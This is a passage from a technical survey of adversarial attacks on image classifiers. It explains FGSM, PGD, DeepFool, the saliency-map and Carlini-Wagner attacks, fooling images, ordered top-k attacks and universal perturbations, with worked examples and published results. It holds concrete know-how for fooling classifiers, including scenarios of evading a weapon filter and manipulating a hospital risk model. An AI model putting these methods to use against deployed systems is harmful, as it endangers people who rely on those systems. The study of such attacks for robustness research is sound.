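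Sournac and colleagues propose a remedy that trains the model to keep its confidence, as well as its label, stable under attack. It improved both measures (to 71.84 percent and 6.52). Their training attack is designed to distort the model's confidence. When they replaced it with an ordinary attack on the label, the score for undetected errors improved slightly, from 6.67 to 6.38 in that comparison, and accuracy barely changed. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from what the model learns to keep stable rather than from training against attacks on confidence.

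### One step: the fast gradient sign method

An untargeted attacker can use the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack by Goodfellow and colleagues that treats the loss as linear near x. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, a small change δ raises the loss by about g · δ, the sum over all pixels of gradient times change. Under an L-infinity budget of ε, the step δ = ε · sign(g) maximizes this sum, and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Under an L2 budget, the best step is instead ε · g / ‖g‖, which moves pixels with larger gradients further.

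The formula names no wrong label, but the gradient does contain a preference. For the loss −log p(x, y), it works out as

g = Σ p(x, k) · (gradient of logit k − gradient of logit y), summed over the wrong classes k.

The attack thus moves towards all wrong classes at once and gives more weight to those the model already finds likely. That can be a poor compromise. Take the cat picture with logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox, and suppose that only two pixels matter. Changing them by d1 and d2 moves dog's logit relative to cat's by 2·d1, and fox's relative to cat's by −3·d1 + 4·d2. The gradient is then

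0.24 × (2, 0) + 0.10 × (−3, 4) = (0.18, 0.40).

Both entries are positive, so with ε = 0.3 the method raises both pixels by 0.3. Dog's gap to cat shrinks from 1.0 to 0.4 and fox's from 1.9 to 1.6, so the label stays "cat". But lowering the first pixel by 0.3 and raising the second by 0.3 moves fox up by 2.1, enough to overtake cat. The picture is therefore vulnerable at this budget. Even though the classifier is linear, the one-step attack misses this change because raising the first pixel brings dog closer to cat but moves fox further away.

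### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent repeats the step with a smaller size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

x(n+1) = Π( x(n) + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x(n)) ).

For an L-infinity budget, the projection Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value, and then to the valid range from 0 to 1. The untargeted version is gradient ascent, since the attacker is raising the loss. The name "projected gradient descent" comes from optimisation, where the same procedure usually lowers a function.

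Recomputing the gradient helps when a network's outputs curve, because the direction that was best at x may no longer be best a few steps later. But it doesn't solve the problem in the cat example. When the method starts from the original picture, it raises both pixels again and ends in the same corner of the allowed region, where the label is still "cat". If the first pixel starts 0.2 lower and the second 0.2 higher, fox looks more promising than dog, and the method reaches the successful corner. Attackers therefore usually repeat the attack several times from random points inside the budget. Even if every run fails, a successful change may still exist.

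Both methods also need a label to move away from. Using the model's prediction on the clean input, C(x), instead of the correct label y avoids label leaking.

### DeepFool and the nearest boundary

The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent are fixed-budget attacks. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard introduced in 2015, is a minimum-norm attack based on an exact result for linear classifiers.

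Let the logit of class k be w_k · x + b_k, where w_k is a list of weights and b_k a constant, and let c be the clean prediction. Write G_k for the gap between the logits of c and k. A change δ closes the gap when

(w_k − w_c) · δ = G_k.

The left side can never exceed ‖w_k − w_c‖ · ‖δ‖ in L2 norms, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Any change that closes the gap must therefore have a size of at least G_k / ‖w_k − w_c‖. A change reaches that minimum if it points straight along w_k − w_c, because then none of the movement is wasted. An untargeted attacker can pick whichever class is cheapest, so the distance to the nearest boundary is

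min over k ≠ c of G_k / ‖w_k − w_c‖.

The nearest wrong label is the one with the smallest ratio of gap to weight-difference length, which may not be the one with the smallest gap. In the cat example, dog has a gap of 1.0 and a weight difference of (2, 0), which has length 2, so its distance is 0.5. Fox has a gap of 1.9, but its weight difference of (−3, 4) has length 5, so its distance is only 0.38. Fox is therefore the nearest wrong label, even though the model gives it the lowest probability. For an L-infinity budget, the denominator is the sum of the absolute weight differences. This sum is 7 for fox, which gives a distance of 0.27, so a budget of 0.3 was enough.

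For a neural network, DeepFool replaces each w_k with the gradient of logit k at the current image, finds the nearest boundary of this linear approximation, and moves the image there. Because the real boundary is curved, the image may not have crossed it, so DeepFool repeats the process from the new image until the label changes. It also lengthens the final change slightly, usually by 2 percent, so that the image ends up just across the boundary rather than on it. Each step needs a separate gradient for every candidate class, so implementations for large label sets often consider only the ten classes the model ranked highest.

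DeepFool gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest change that causes misclassification, because a better search might find a smaller one. Serban, Poll and Visser describe CLEVER, an attempt at a lower limit that divides each logit gap by the fastest rate at which that gap can change near x. For a linear classifier, that rate is the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, so the formula gives the same distance as DeepFool. For a network, the rate must be estimated, and Serban, Poll and Visser report that Goodfellow later showed the estimates could be wrong even in theoretical settings.

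DeepFool's results also connect confidence reduction with untargeted misclassification. When an image has barely crossed a decision boundary, the model gives two labels nearly equal scores. A system that rejects uncertain predictions may therefore reject the image, as Galil and El-Yaniv note of ordinary adversarial examples. To get a wrong label accepted, the attacker also has to raise the model's confidence in it, which researchers have mostly studied in targeted attacks.

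### What "any wrong label" hides

Sometimes any wrong label is enough. Flowers and colleagues consider a radio transmitter that must keep an eavesdropper from identifying how its signal is encoded, and it makes little difference which wrong encoding the eavesdropper picks. In other settings, some errors matter much more than others. ImageNet has separate classes for dozens of dog breeds, and even for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Getting a classifier to confuse those last two counts as a full success for an untargeted attack, just as getting it to label a dog as a lorry does.

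In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) examined which wrong labels adversarial images receive. They took the 19,025 ImageNet validation images that seven networks all classified correctly and attacked them with projected gradient descent and with Carlini and Wagner's method. Each attack tried to make one network predict a chosen class. They then tested the resulting images on the other networks and counted any wrong label there as a success, which gave 289,244 adversarial examples.

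Of these, 71.1 percent received a label that the fooled network had ranked in its top five for the original image, and 59.6 percent received one from its top three. The correct label always ranked first for the original image, so the top five included only four of the 999 possible wrong labels. Ozbulak and colleagues also used ImageNet's category hierarchy to check how often the wrong label came from the same group as the correct one. The last column of the table gives the share expected if errors were spread evenly across all wrong labels.

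| Group of the original image | Classes in group | Wrong label in same group | If errors fell evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Musical instruments | 26 | 38.6% | 2.5% |
| Weapons | 7 | 16.4% | 0.6% |
| Aircraft | 4 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that many untargeted successes are plausible mistakes, and ask whether confusing two brown dog breeds matters as much as misreading a road sign. How much a mistake matters depends on the attacker's goal. Someone hiding a weapon from an image filter gains nothing if the filter reports a different weapon, so about one in six of the successes on weapon images would fail for that purpose.

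The figures do not measure how often the wrong label is a near-synonym. A husky and a chihuahua are both canines, but the words are not interchangeable, so the share of near-synonyms among the canine errors must be well below 84.6 percent. A network may also rank an unrelated object second, so a label in the top five need not be close in meaning to the correct one. The totals count examples rather than images, so images that are easier to attack carry more weight. Canines make up 13 percent of the images but 18 percent of the successful examples, which gives dog breeds more influence on the overall figures.

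The conclusion is also limited because the examples were made for one network and tested on another, with a large L-infinity budget of 38/255, or about 0.15. An untargeted attack run directly on the victim network, such as DeepFool, might produce a different mix of labels. Still, although the attacks targeted a particular class, other networks mostly assigned the images to classes near the original one. This suggests that the attacks' ability to move images away from the correct label transferred much better than their ability to move them towards the chosen one.

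### Driving the correct label out of the top k

One way to rule out the mildest errors is the top-k goal of Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, whose attack succeeds only when at least k wrong classes score higher than y. Li and colleagues list this attack among those that alter only a few pixels.

This stricter goal also guarantees a loss of confidence. If k classes all have a higher probability than y, then the probability of y must be below 1/(k + 1). An ordinary untargeted success only ensures that the correct label's probability is below one half, while removing the label from the top five ensures that it is below one sixth.

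To push y out of the top k classes, an attacker can adapt projected gradient descent to increase the k-th highest wrong logit minus the logit of y. Increasing −log p(x + δ, y) is less reliable, because one wrong class could take nearly all the probability while y stays in second place.

The linear classifier shows how the required change grows with k. To push y out of the top k, the image must cross at least k of the boundaries between y and the other classes, so the change can't be smaller than the k-th shortest of the distances in DeepFool's formula. It may have to be much larger if the boundaries lie in different directions. In the cat example, the distances are 0.38 for fox and 0.5 for dog. Pushing cat out of the top two means crossing both boundaries, which takes a change of (0.5, 0.85), with an L2 size of 0.99. That is about 2.6 times the smallest change that alters the label, because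 the shortest change that reaches the fox boundary lowers the first pixel, while reaching the dog boundary requires raising it.

Even when the goal is to push the correct label out of the top five, the wrong labels can be close to it in meaning. An attack can succeed on a picture of a husky by filling all five places with other dog breeds, which would not affect a system that only detects whether the picture shows a dog. To exclude such cases, the goal has to specify which wrong labels count as success, or accept only one.

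## Targeted and source-target misclassification

In a targeted attack, which Papernot and colleagues called source/target misclassification, the attacker has to raise the score of the target class t above every other score. Lowering the correct label's score is not enough, because another wrong label could then score highest.

### Raising one score instead of lowering one

Two details change in the fast gradient sign method and in projected gradient descent. The loss refers to the target class, −log p(x + δ, t), and the attacker moves against its gradient instead of along it. The gradient is

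g = Σ p(x, k) · (gradient of logit k − gradient of logit t), summed over all classes k other than t.

Moving against g raises the logit of t relative to the others, with the most weight on the classes that the model finds likeliest.

In the two-pixel cat example, the probabilities are 0.66 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for fox. If the target is fox, the gradient is

0.66 × (3, −4) + 0.24 × (5, −4) = (3.18, −3.60).

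With ε = 0.3, the attacker therefore lowers the first pixel by 0.3 and raises the second by 0.3. This raises fox's score by 2.1 relative to cat's, more than the gap of 1.9, so the label changes to "fox". The untargeted one-step attack did not find this change with the same ε. If the target is dog, the same targeted method fails because it raises dog's score relative to cat's by only 0.6 of the 1.0 needed.

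A targeted attack can find an error that an untargeted attack misses. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate alternative to attacking every target in turn and keeping the result closest to the original input.

### The L-BFGS attack

The weighted sum that Szegedy and colleagues minimised to approximate the smallest change r for a target label l was

c · ‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l).

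They used L-BFGS, an optimisation method that estimates how a function curves from its last few gradients, so it can take better steps than plain gradient descent. A box-constrained version keeps pixel values in the valid range.

The constant c multiplies the size of the change, so it sets the trade-off between keeping the change small and reaching the target label. If c is large, the optimiser barely alters the image and the label stays the same, while a very small c lets the image reach the target label but may change it more than necessary. The attacker therefore runs the whole optimisation for several values of c and compares the results. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they searched for the smallest c that works, which would favour large changes if taken literally. Carlini and Wagner say the search is for the c that gives the smallest distance.

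This procedure would find the smallest change exactly if the loss were convex, because a convex loss has no misleading local minima. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the procedure gives only an upper limit on the smallest change. The changes it found in the ostrich experiment were still very small, with an average distortion over 64 images of 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 255 steps in brightness.

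### The saliency-map attack

L-BFGS spreads a faint change over the whole image. Papernot and colleagues instead wanted to alter as few pixels as possible, by as much as necessary, which means keeping the L0 norm of the change small. Later authors call their method the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA).

The Jacobian is a table of derivatives with one entry for each pair of pixel and output, or 7,840 entries for an MNIST classifier. The gradient of a loss gives only one number per pixel, which mixes the effects on all the classes. The Jacobian lists the effect on each class separately, so the attacker can see, for example, that brightening one pixel raises the scores for both "4" and "9". Papernot and colleagues take the derivatives of the logits because softmax makes the derivatives of the probabilities too extreme to be informative.

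For a target t, the attacker reads two numbers for each pixel from the Jacobian:

- α is the derivative of the target's logit.
- β is the sum of the derivatives of all the other logits.

Brightening the pixel helps if α is positive and β is negative. The pixel's score is then α · |β|, and otherwise it is 0. The scores of all the pixels form the saliency map.

Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues score pixels in pairs. In their example, one pixel has an α of 5 and a β of 0.1, and another has an α of −0.5 and a β of −6. Each fails one of the conditions. Together they have an α of 4.5 and a β of −5.9, so the pair qualifies with a score of 26.55. The full attack works as follows:

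1. Compute the Jacobian for the current image.
2. Add up α and β for every pair of pixels still in the search. Among the pairs with a positive α and a negative β, choose the one with the highest score.
3. Set both pixels to full brightness and remove them from the search.
4. Stop if the model now predicts t, if the number of changed pixels has reached the limit, or if no pixels are left. Otherwise, return to step 1.

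An MNIST image has 306,936 pixel pairs to compare in the first round. Carlini and Wagner estimate that an ImageNet photograph would take about 2^36 (69 billion) operations per round, which makes the attack unusable on ImageNet. They also found that its success rate dropped sharply when they scored single pixels instead of pairs.

Because β treats all the other classes alike, the attack can also skip useful changes. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 and the logit of the least likely class by 15. The attack would not change that pixel, even though the least likely class has no chance of becoming the prediction.

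### 270,000 attempts on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on LeNet, a small network for recognising digits. They took 10,000 images from each of MNIST's training, validation and test sets and tried to make the network classify every image as each of the nine wrong digits, 270,000 attempts in all. Each attempt could change at most 14.5 percent of the pixels, or 112 of 784.

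The network gave the target label in 97.10 percent of the attempts. The successful attempts changed an average of 4.02 percent of the pixels, or about 32 pixels. The average across all attempts was 4.44 percent. Each attempt took less than a second.

If an attack turns a 3 into a genuine 8, the network is not wrong to call it an 8, so Papernot and colleagues also asked people to read the altered digits. People read 90 percent of the digits correctly when the attack had changed less than 14.29 percent of the pixels, compared with 95.3 percent of unaltered digits. Above that level, they read 71 percent correctly. The 14.5 percent limit is therefore close to the point where the original label stops being reliable, but a typical successful attack changes far fewer pixels.

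#### Differences between the 90 class pairs

The success rate depended on both the source digit and the target digit. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were the hardest to get misclassified as a chosen target, and images of 1, 7 and 9 were the easiest. It was very hard to make the classifier output 1 or 7, but easy to make it output 0, 8 or 9. Pairs with low success rates also required changing the most pixels, especially when the target was 1.

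Part of this pattern may come from the attack rather than the network. The attacker could only brighten pixels, which adds strokes to a white digit on a black background. Adding strokes can turn a 1 into an 8, but turning an 8 into a 1 would be easier by removing strokes. Papernot and colleagues also tried a version that only darkens pixels. It reached the target in 64.7 percent of 9,000 attempts, so it was no better overall, but different pairs of digits may be difficult for it.

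To compare pairs with a single number, Papernot and colleagues defined the hardness of turning source class s into target class t:

H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ

Here τ is the success rate and ε(s, t, τ) is the average share of pixels changed at that success rate. Hardness is the area under the curve of distortion against success. The estimate comes from running the attack with nine limits, from 0.3 to 38.3 percent of the pixels, and joining the nine results with straight lines.

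Suppose three limits give success rates of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, with average distortions of 1, 3 and 5 percent. The hardness is then 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.0. If the success rate for another pair stays at 0.6 under the third limit, the second term is 0 and the hardness is only 0.8, even though this pair is harder to attack. A pair for which no attack succeeds would have a hardness of 0. The measure therefore works only if nearly all attempts succeed at the highest limit, as they probably did on MNIST.

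Calculating hardness requires running thousands of attacks, so Papernot and colleagues also proposed an "adversarial distance" that a defender can compute for a single image before running any attack. It is 1 minus the share of positive entries in the first saliency map, so an image with few useful pixels for a given target has a distance close to 1. Averaged over each class pair, the distance roughly matched the measured hardness.

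#### Leaving the source class

Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during the attacks to find out why some source-target pairs were harder. The harder pairs needed more changed pixels before the network stopped predicting the source class. After that, the number of further changes needed to reach the target was similar across pairs. They link this to the network's confidence, which is higher for some source digits than for others.

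Every pixel in these attacks was chosen to favour a particular target, even while the network still predicted the source class. An untargeted attacker could have left the source class with fewer changes, so these results don't show that targeted and untargeted attacks need nearly the same number of changes. Choosing pixels for a target also explains how the number of changes made before the prediction leaves the source class can depend on the target, as it must if 1 and 7 are harder to reach than 8 from the same starting images.

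### The Carlini-Wagner objective

Carlini and Wagner's objective compares the target only with its strongest competitor. If Z(x′, k) is the logit of class k for the altered image x′, the objective is

f(x′) = max( max over k ≠ t of Z(x′, k) − Z(x′, t), −κ ).

For the L2 version of the attack, they minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ).

When κ = 0, f equals the target's deficit while another class leads, so minimising f shrinks that deficit. Once the target leads, f stays at 0 and the optimiser minimises only the size of the change. The model therefore only just assigns the resulting image to the target class. In contrast, the loss −log p(x′, t) keeps decreasing as the probability of t rises, even after the label has changed.

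Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives on MNIST. With random targets, three objectives based directly on probabilities reached the target in 44 to 55 percent of cases. The logit objective and the usual loss both succeeded every time, but the logit objective required a smaller average L2 change (3.47 versus 4.35).

Carlini and Wagner attribute the difference to the constant c, which here multiplies the objective instead of the distance. The target's probability is almost flat near the original image, so an objective based on it needs a c of about a million on average before the optimiser moves at all. A little further on, the probability climbs steeply, and with the same c the optimiser effectively ignores the size of the change. The target's logit rises almost in a straight line between the original image and the adversarial one, so a single c can work all the way. The attacker wants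 the smallest c that succeeds, and they search for it by binary search.

#### The confidence parameter κ

With κ above 0, the objective keeps falling until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by κ. At that margin, the target is at least e^κ times as probable as the next most likely class. In a ten-class model, a margin of κ = 5 gives the target a probability of at least 0.94. An attacker can use a high κ against a system that rejects uncertain predictions.

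Higher confidence requires a larger change. In the cat example, the smallest L2 change that reaches fox is 0.38 and gives fox a probability of 0.45, tied with cat. With κ = 1, the attacker has to raise fox's logit relative to cat's by 2.9 instead of 1.9, so the change grows to 0.58 and fox's probability rises to 0.70.

A larger κ also helps adversarial examples transfer. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST models on separate halves of the training data and attacked one. The share of examples that also fooled the other rose steadily with κ, reaching nearly 100 percent at κ = 20. A similar transfer rate to a model protected by defensive distillation required κ = 40.

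### Targets without a source image

Fooling images come from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014). Papernot and colleagues gave them as their example of an attack without a source image. The attacker has no perturbation budget because there is no original to stay close to.

Nguyen and colleagues mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs the network's scores but not its gradients. A single run searches for images for all target classes at once. The algorithm stores the best image found so far for each class. It repeatedly copies one of these images, changes the copy at random, and stores the result for any class in which it scores higher than the current best.

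In one version, the program altered pixels independently, which produced images like television static. In the other, it evolved small formulas that compute a colour from a pixel's position, which produced regular patterns. Both versions produced images that a network trained on MNIST labelled as digits with 99.99 percent confidence. On ImageNet, the static images reached a median confidence of only 21.59 percent across the thousand classes, although confidence passed 99 percent for 45 of them. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11 percent. Gradient ascent on the target's probability also fooled the network, with a third kind of image.

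Dogs and cats were the hardest ImageNet targets. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this may be because there are many similar breeds, since an image that scores highly for one spaniel tends to score highly for the others, and the target's score has to be the highest. Another possibility is that the network learned to recognize dogs and cats better because it was trained on so many images of them.

"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" mainly attributes fooling images to classifiers learning only the boundaries between classes. The region a classifier assigns to "starfish" can be far larger than the region that pictures of starfish occupy, and the classifier is highly confident about an image deep inside it, however strange the image looks. In the paper's experiments, adding a class for fooling images and retraining reduced the median confidence of newly evolved patterns on ImageNet from 88.1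 to 11.7 percent, but gave no protection on MNIST even after 15 rounds.

#### Digits from a blank image

Papernot and colleagues ran the saliency-map attack on a black image, once with each digit as the target. They noted that 0, 2, 3 and 5 were clearly recognisable in the resulting images, and took this as evidence that the saliency map finds pixels that matter for the class. But if a person can also see a 3 in the image, labelling it "3" is hardly a misclassification.

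Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their stronger attacks, and none of the digits were recognisable. Their network already classified the black image as a 1 and an all-white image as an 8, so those two targets required no change. The digits in the first experiment were therefore visible mainly because the attack changed more pixels than it had to for the network to output the target class.

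#### Imitating an internal representation

The target need not be a label. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, chose a second image as a guide and altered the first so that the network's internal layers responded to it as they did to the guide. If φ(x) is the list of activations in a chosen layer and g is the guide image, the attacker solves

minimise ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(g)‖, subject to an L-infinity budget on δ.

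If the two lists match exactly, every later layer computes the same result for both images, and the altered image receives the guide's label, confidence and second choice. This is a stricter goal than reaching a target label, because a very different list of activations could also produce that label. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) uses the same kind of distance but allows any list of activations as the target, including one that doesn't come from a real image. Such attacks can also target systems without fixed classes, such as software that compares the activations of two photographs to decide whether they show the same face.

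### Choosing the target class

An attacker with a practical purpose already knows which label to aim for, but researchers measuring a model's vulnerability have to choose one, and their choice affects the result.

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used as the target the class to which the model gives the lowest probability on the clean image. They argued that untargeted attacks on ImageNet often produce uninteresting errors, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog. The least likely class is usually very different from the correct one, so targeting it produces errors such as mistaking a dog for an aeroplane. They saw no need for this on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which have few classes, all clearly distinct.

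In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) chose by hand, for each of 100 ImageNet images, a target label far in meaning from the correct one. They wanted to know whether an adversarial example made to get the target label from one model would also get that label from another. With existing attacks, it almost never did.

Carlini and Wagner reported results for three ways of choosing the target label. The average case uses a random wrong label. For the best and worst cases, they attacked every wrong label and kept the one that was easiest or hardest to reach, respectively.

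| Target | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One label for all images, such as "ostrich" | Many kinds of image can reach that label | Whether other labels are as easy to reach |
| Random wrong label | The typical cost of a chosen error | The cost of any particular error |
| Least likely class | The attacker can usually cause a drastic error | Whether some other label is harder still |
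| Distant class picked by hand | The attacker can cause an error that people find serious | Whether other researchers' choices would give the same result |
| Best case | The model can be made to err | Whether the error is of any use to the attacker |
| Worst case | The attacker can obtain any label | How much a typical target costs |

The least likely class is not always the hardest target. In the cat example, the least likely class is fox, which is also the nearest wrong label. The target can also differ between models for the same photograph, because two networks may rank the classes differently.

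The measured success of a targeted attack also depends on whether the model must output the target class or just make any error. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues used a one-step attack aimed at the least likely class, which cut a network's accuracy on ImageNet from 78.4 percent to between 27 and 31 percent. They measured accuracy, so any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker. Carlini and Wagner tried a one-step attack on the same type of network but counted only images that received the least likely label, and the attack never succeeded.

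ImageNet has a thousand classes, so testing every wrong label takes a lot of computation. Carlini and Wagner instead estimated the best and worst cases from 100 random targets per image. The easiest and hardest of the 999 wrong labels each have only about a one in ten chance of being in the sample, so the estimates are likely to make the best case look too hard and the worst case too easy.

None of these rules predicts how hard it is to cause one particular error. The MNIST results varied so much between source-target pairs that an average over random targets would mislead an attacker who needs the model to output a 1, or a defender who cares only about that mistake.

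### Ordered lists of targets

A targeted attack can succeed while the correct label stays in second place. Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*, measured how often the correct label stays in the model's top five answers after a targeted attack on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner's attack, with 1,000 optimisation steps for each value of c, reached the target every time, but the correct label stayed in the top five for 87.0 percent of the images, with an average rank of 2.6. With only 30 steps, the changes to the images were larger and the share fell to 50.5 percent. The correct label moves less when the attacker minimises the change more effectively, because the objective gives no reward for pushing it down further.

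This matters if the system uses several of the model's answers. Zhang and Wu therefore defined an ordered top-k attack, in which the attacker specifies a list of k wrong labels and succeeds only if the model's top k answers are exactly those labels in that order. One method extends Carlini and Wagner's objective into a sum with one term for each position, so that the first target has to score higher than every other class, the second higher than every class except the first, and so on. Zhang and Wu's method instead specifies a full set of probabilities, with the targets at the top in the right order, and moves the model's output towards it. It needed smaller changes to the input than the extended objective. Targets far from the correct label, in meaning or in the model's original scores, were harder to reach.

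*QuadAttack* (2023) extends the idea to lists of up to 20 labels and suggests why an attacker might want to control a whole list. Suppose a hospital's model rates a patient as "Very High Risk" and an attacker wants to delay treatment. Changing the model's answers to "Low, Very High, Minimal" could arouse suspicion because the order is odd, but a list of neighbouring risk levels would look normal.

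Long lists also make it impossible to find the best or worst case by trying every list. ImageNet has 999 wrong labels for each image, but about 985 trillion ordered lists of five wrong labels.

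## Universal perturbations that work on many inputs

Most of the attacks described so far use the gradient at a particular image x to compute a change for that image. In October 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that adding a single faint pattern to ImageNet photographs changed the network's label for most of them, even though those photographs had not been used to compute the pattern. Once an attacker has such a pattern, they can attack a new image by adding the pattern to it, with no gradient and no further access to the model.

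### Two parameters

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call a vector v universal if it meets two constraints:

- ‖v‖ ≤ ξ.
- C(x + v) ≠ C(x) with probability at least 1 − δ, for an image x drawn at random.

The norm limit ξ is a perturbation budget. The failure allowance δ (here a number, not a perturbation) is the share of images on which the attack may fail. With ξ = 10 and δ = 0.2, the attacker needs a vector that shifts no pixel value by more than 10 and changes the predicted label of at least 80 percent of images. The definition compares the new prediction with the prediction on the clean image, so the attacker can compute v from unlabelled photographs.

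*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) states that no natural cutoff for δ separates universal perturbations from the rest, and that the choice of cutoff depends on context. For example, a vector that changes 30 percent of labels is universal for δ = 0.7 but not for δ = 0.2.

### Building the vector one image at a time

The attacker collects a set of images, starts with v = 0, and goes through the set repeatedly:

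1. Take the next image x. If C(x + v) already differs from C(x), move on.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest extra push r, in L2 norm, that makes C(x + v + r) differ from C(x). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use DeepFool for this.
3. Replace v with v + r and project it back to the norm limit, by clipping each entry for an L-infinity limit or by shrinking the whole vector to length ξ for an L2 limit.
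4. After the last image, measure the fooling ratio on the set. Stop if it exceeds 1 − δ, and otherwise make another pass.

Adjusting v to change one image's label can undo the change to another's. Suppose v has only two entries, v1 and v2, each limited to 0.3 in size, and the set has three images. Image A changes label when v1 reaches 0.2, image B when v1 + 2·v2 reaches 0.6, and image C when v1 falls to −0.1. No v can change both A and C, so at most two of the three labels can change. If the attacker visits the images in the order C, A, B, then v moves from (−0.1, 0) to (0.2, 0) to (0.28, 0.16), which changes the labels of A and B. In the order A, B, C, the last step always returns v1 to −0.1, and every pass ends with only C changed. An attacker who wants to change at least 60 percent of the labels would therefore finish after one pass in the first order but never in the second.

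The algorithm looks for any vector within the limit rather than the smallest one, and many vectors qualify. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the images five times and got five different perturbations for GoogLeNet. The cosine of the angle between any two was at most 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular.

*A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes the original algorithm as slow because it processes one image at a time. Most later methods drop this approach. Park and colleagues, for example, use projected gradient descent on the average loss over a batch of images, so each step is a compromise between all the images in the batch.

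### Results on ImageNet

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each perturbation from 10,000 training photographs, about ten per class, and tested it on the 50,000 validation images. The table gives the fooling ratios, in percent, for an L-infinity limit of 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. Each row is a perturbation computed for one network, and each column is a network it was tested on.

| Computed for | CaffeNet | VGG-F | VGG-19 | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
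|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | **93.3** | 74.0 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| VGG-F | 71.8 | **93.7** | 42.1 | 42.1 | 47.4 | 48.4 |
| VGG-19 | 57.2 | 64.0 | **77.8** | 73.5 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| VGG-16 | 55.8 | 63.4 | 73.1 | **78.3** | 63.4 | 56.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 45.5 | 47.0 | **84.0** | 50.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 43.8 | 46.2 | 39.8 | 39.2 | 45.5 | **78.9** |

Each perturbation changed between 77.8 and 93.7 percent of the labels predicted by the network it was made for. These rates were within two percentage points of those on the images used to compute the perturbations, so the perturbations generalised to new images. With an L2 limit of 2,000, about 4 percent of the norm of an average image, the rates ranged from 82.0 to 90.3 percent.

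An attacker can compute a universal perturbation from a small number of images. A perturbation computed from 500 photographs, or one for every two ImageNet classes on average, changed more than 30 percent of GoogLeNet's labels on the validation set. Zhang and colleagues' survey describes a 2018 method that used 64 images and changed around 60 percent of labels on other networks.

The 2016 figures also understate how vulnerable these networks were. The survey lists a later method that changed 97.4 percent of VGG-16's labels under the same L-infinity limit, compared with 78.3 percent in 2016. A version of that method that used artificial jigsaw patterns instead of ImageNet photographs still changed 89.5 percent.

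### Across images and across models

The off-diagonal entries measure transfer between networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call their perturbations "doubly universal" because they work on unseen images and, to a lesser extent, on unseen networks. The formal definition covers only images and has no parameter for the share of networks that v must fool. A perturbation can have one property without the other. One tailored to a single photograph may fool a dozen networks, and one that fools a network on nearly every photograph may rarely fool another network.

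Universal perturbations transfer best between similar architectures. The transfer rates between VGG-16 and VGG-19 and between VGG-F and CaffeNet all exceed 70 percent, while the highest rate between different families in the table is much lower. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues single out the VGG-19 perturbation because it fooled every other network on more than 53 percent of images, but their figures show that the VGG-16 perturbation did slightly better, fooling every other network on at least 55.8 percent.

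Zhang and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that the better a universal perturbation works on the network it was made for, the better it transfers to others. One attack in their comparison is a clear exception, even though its developers designed it to transfer. It changed more labels than the 2016 algorithm on VGG-19, the network both perturbations were made for (94.0 percent against 77.8 percent), but fewer on ResNet-152 (36.4 percent against 58.0 percent).

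Transfer is even weaker when the attacker chooses a target class. Park and colleagues made targeted perturbations on one ResNet-18 and tried them on a VGG-16 and on a second ResNet-18 trained from a different random start. For every target class, perturbations made for single images made the new network predict the target class more often than universal ones did.

### Why one direction works for so many images

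Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their universal perturbation changed CaffeNet's label for 85 percent of images, compared with 10 percent for random noise. Both had an L2 norm of 2,000.

Random noise is inefficient because only a small part of it points towards the decision boundary. In d dimensions, a random vector has about 1/√d of its length along any given direction, so it must be about √d times as long as the shortest change that crosses the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise needs a length of about 20,000 to make a classifier mislabel most ImageNet images. An image has roughly 150,000 values, so √d is about 390, and the nearest boundary is about 50 away. The universal vector, at about 2,000, is therefore some 40 times as long as a typical image-specific change, but only a tenth as long as random noise with the same effect.

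A single vector can do much better than noise only if the boundaries near different images face in related directions. To test whether they do, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest label-changing perturbation for each of many validation images. Such a perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary it reaches, so it shows which way the boundary faces. They scaled these perturbations to equal length and used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that best account for a set of vectors. A small number of directions accounted for most of the set, far fewer than were needed for random vectors.

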